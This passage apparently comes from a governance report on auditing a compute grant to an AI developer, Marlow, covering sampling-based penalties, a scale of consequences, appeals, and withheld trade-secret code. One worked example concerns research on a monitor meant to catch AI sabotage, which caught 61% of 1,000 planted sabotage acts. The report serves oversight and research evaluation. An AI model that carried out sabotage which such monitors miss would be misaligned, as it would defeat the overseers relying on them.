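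The funder can't base the penalty only on the false jobs in the sample, either. If 8 of the 400 jobs are false, a sample of 100 will contain two of them on average, so Marlow would pay for only a quarter of the misused hours. Once the auditors find a false job, they should check the rest of the register or apply the sample's error rate to all the hours. If they apply the error rate, Marlow should have a chance to show that the true figure is lower, as participants in Horizon Europe do.

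### A scale of consequences

| Finding | Compute | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Sound research with a disappointing result | Continues | Full credit; Marlow publishes the result |
| Weak research, honestly reported | Continues, but new hours for that project wait for a better plan | Marlow repeats the test or withdraws the claim |
| Breach that Marlow reports before the auditors draw their sample | Continues | Marlow returns any misused hours and fixes the cause |
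| Breach that the auditors find | New jobs stop until Marlow fixes the cause | Marlow also returns any misused hours and pays 1.5 times their value |
| Falsified records or refusal to let the auditors in | All jobs stop | The funder can end the grant, recover its value and bar Marlow from applying again |

The payment is 1.5 times the value, a little above the minimum of 1.2. It doesn't require proof of intent, because a cheat could nearly always claim to have mislabelled a job by accident. It therefore covers honest mistakes too, but Marlow can avoid it by checking its own register and reporting errors first. The National Cancer Institute treats hospitals similarly if they fix a problem before they know about an audit. If a mislabelled job leaves Marlow under the cap, Marlow only has to correct the label.

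Suspension can ruin good research, so the host should give Marlow 24 hours to save a running job's state before stopping it, unless the job is dangerous. The host should also keep all the saved data, because the auditors may need it and it would be expensive to recreate.

Marlow can correct factual errors in the draft reports, and the final versions include any objections that the auditors reject. Marlow can then appeal to a panel of a scientist, an auditor and a lawyer, none of whom works for Marlow or the office that awarded the grant. The panel has 20 working days to decide. A suspension stays in force during the appeal only if the auditors found falsified records, an unfixed security hole or a refusal of access. If every suspension stayed in force, an audit mistake could stop the research for a month before anyone corrected it.

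### A milestone missed because the idea didn't work

At the end of month 12, Marlow reports that its monitor caught 610 of the 1,000 planted acts of sabotage, or 61%, which is below the target of 90%. The scientists rerun the saved monitor and get the same result. They also find that Marlow tried all three training methods in its research plan, gave each the promised amount of compute, and reported every test.

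They rate the result as supported. Marlow did the work and learned that these methods aren't good enough, which could save other researchers from wasting time on them. Marlow keeps its compute and agrees on a new plan with the funder. Cutting the grant would encourage the next developer to choose easier tests.

The compliance auditors find emails from month 8 in which the project manager wrote that 90% was unachievable. She didn't tell the funder until month 12, so Marlow broke the warning term. Marlow didn't misuse any hours, so it has nothing to return or pay for, but it must set up a working warning procedure before it can start new jobs. The breach does not affect the scientific rating.

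If the third training method had used only 2,000 of the planned 200,000 GPU-hours, the scientists could no longer conclude that it didn't work, because Marlow would have barely tried it. They would pass the job numbers to the compliance team, which would look for the missing hours. Marlow may have had a good reason to stop early, such as a flaw that appeared in the first hour, and it should have recorded that reason in its notes from that week. If the hours went to a product instead, the breach would partly explain the disappointing result.

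### Records withheld as trade secrets

In another version of the audit, Marlow declares no other work. Three of the 46 draws fall on jobs whose code it refuses to show because the code contains trade secrets. The lead first offers to let two scientists read the code at Marlow's office without taking notes. If Marlow still refuses, it can choose an independent expert from a list agreed at the start of the grant. The expert reads the code and tells the auditors only whether it fits the declared purpose.

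If Marlow rejects both offers, the auditors count all three draws as failures. Similarly, Australia's auditing standards board, AUASB, requires an auditor to treat a selected item as an error if she can't test it in any suitable way. An older version of the US standard from PCAOB is more flexible. It doesn't require the auditor to examine the missing items if counting them as errors wouldn't change her conclusion.

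In Marlow's case, the two rules lead to the same result. With three unresolved draws out of 46, an estimated 6.5% or so of the hours are unsupported, above the cap. Even one unresolved draw would be too many, because the auditors chose 46 on the assumption that they would find no errors. To allow for one and still be 90% confident that the unsupported share was below 5%, they would have needed 77 draws.

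The compliance auditors therefore rate compliance with the cap as impossible to determine and report that Marlow withheld the records. They don't accuse it of training a product, since the code may really be secret. But Baker and colleagues note that the rules can define refusing to cooperate as itself a breach. Marlow's agreement should do so and treat any hours the company won't explain as misused. Otherwise, a developer could hide misuse by calling it a trade secret.

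Marlow would have to return those hours and pay the penalty for them. Refusing to show the code for three jobs isn't the same as refusing to let the auditors in, so the rest of its research could restart once it had agreed how to handle secret code in future. The simplest solution would be to run such jobs on its own processors.
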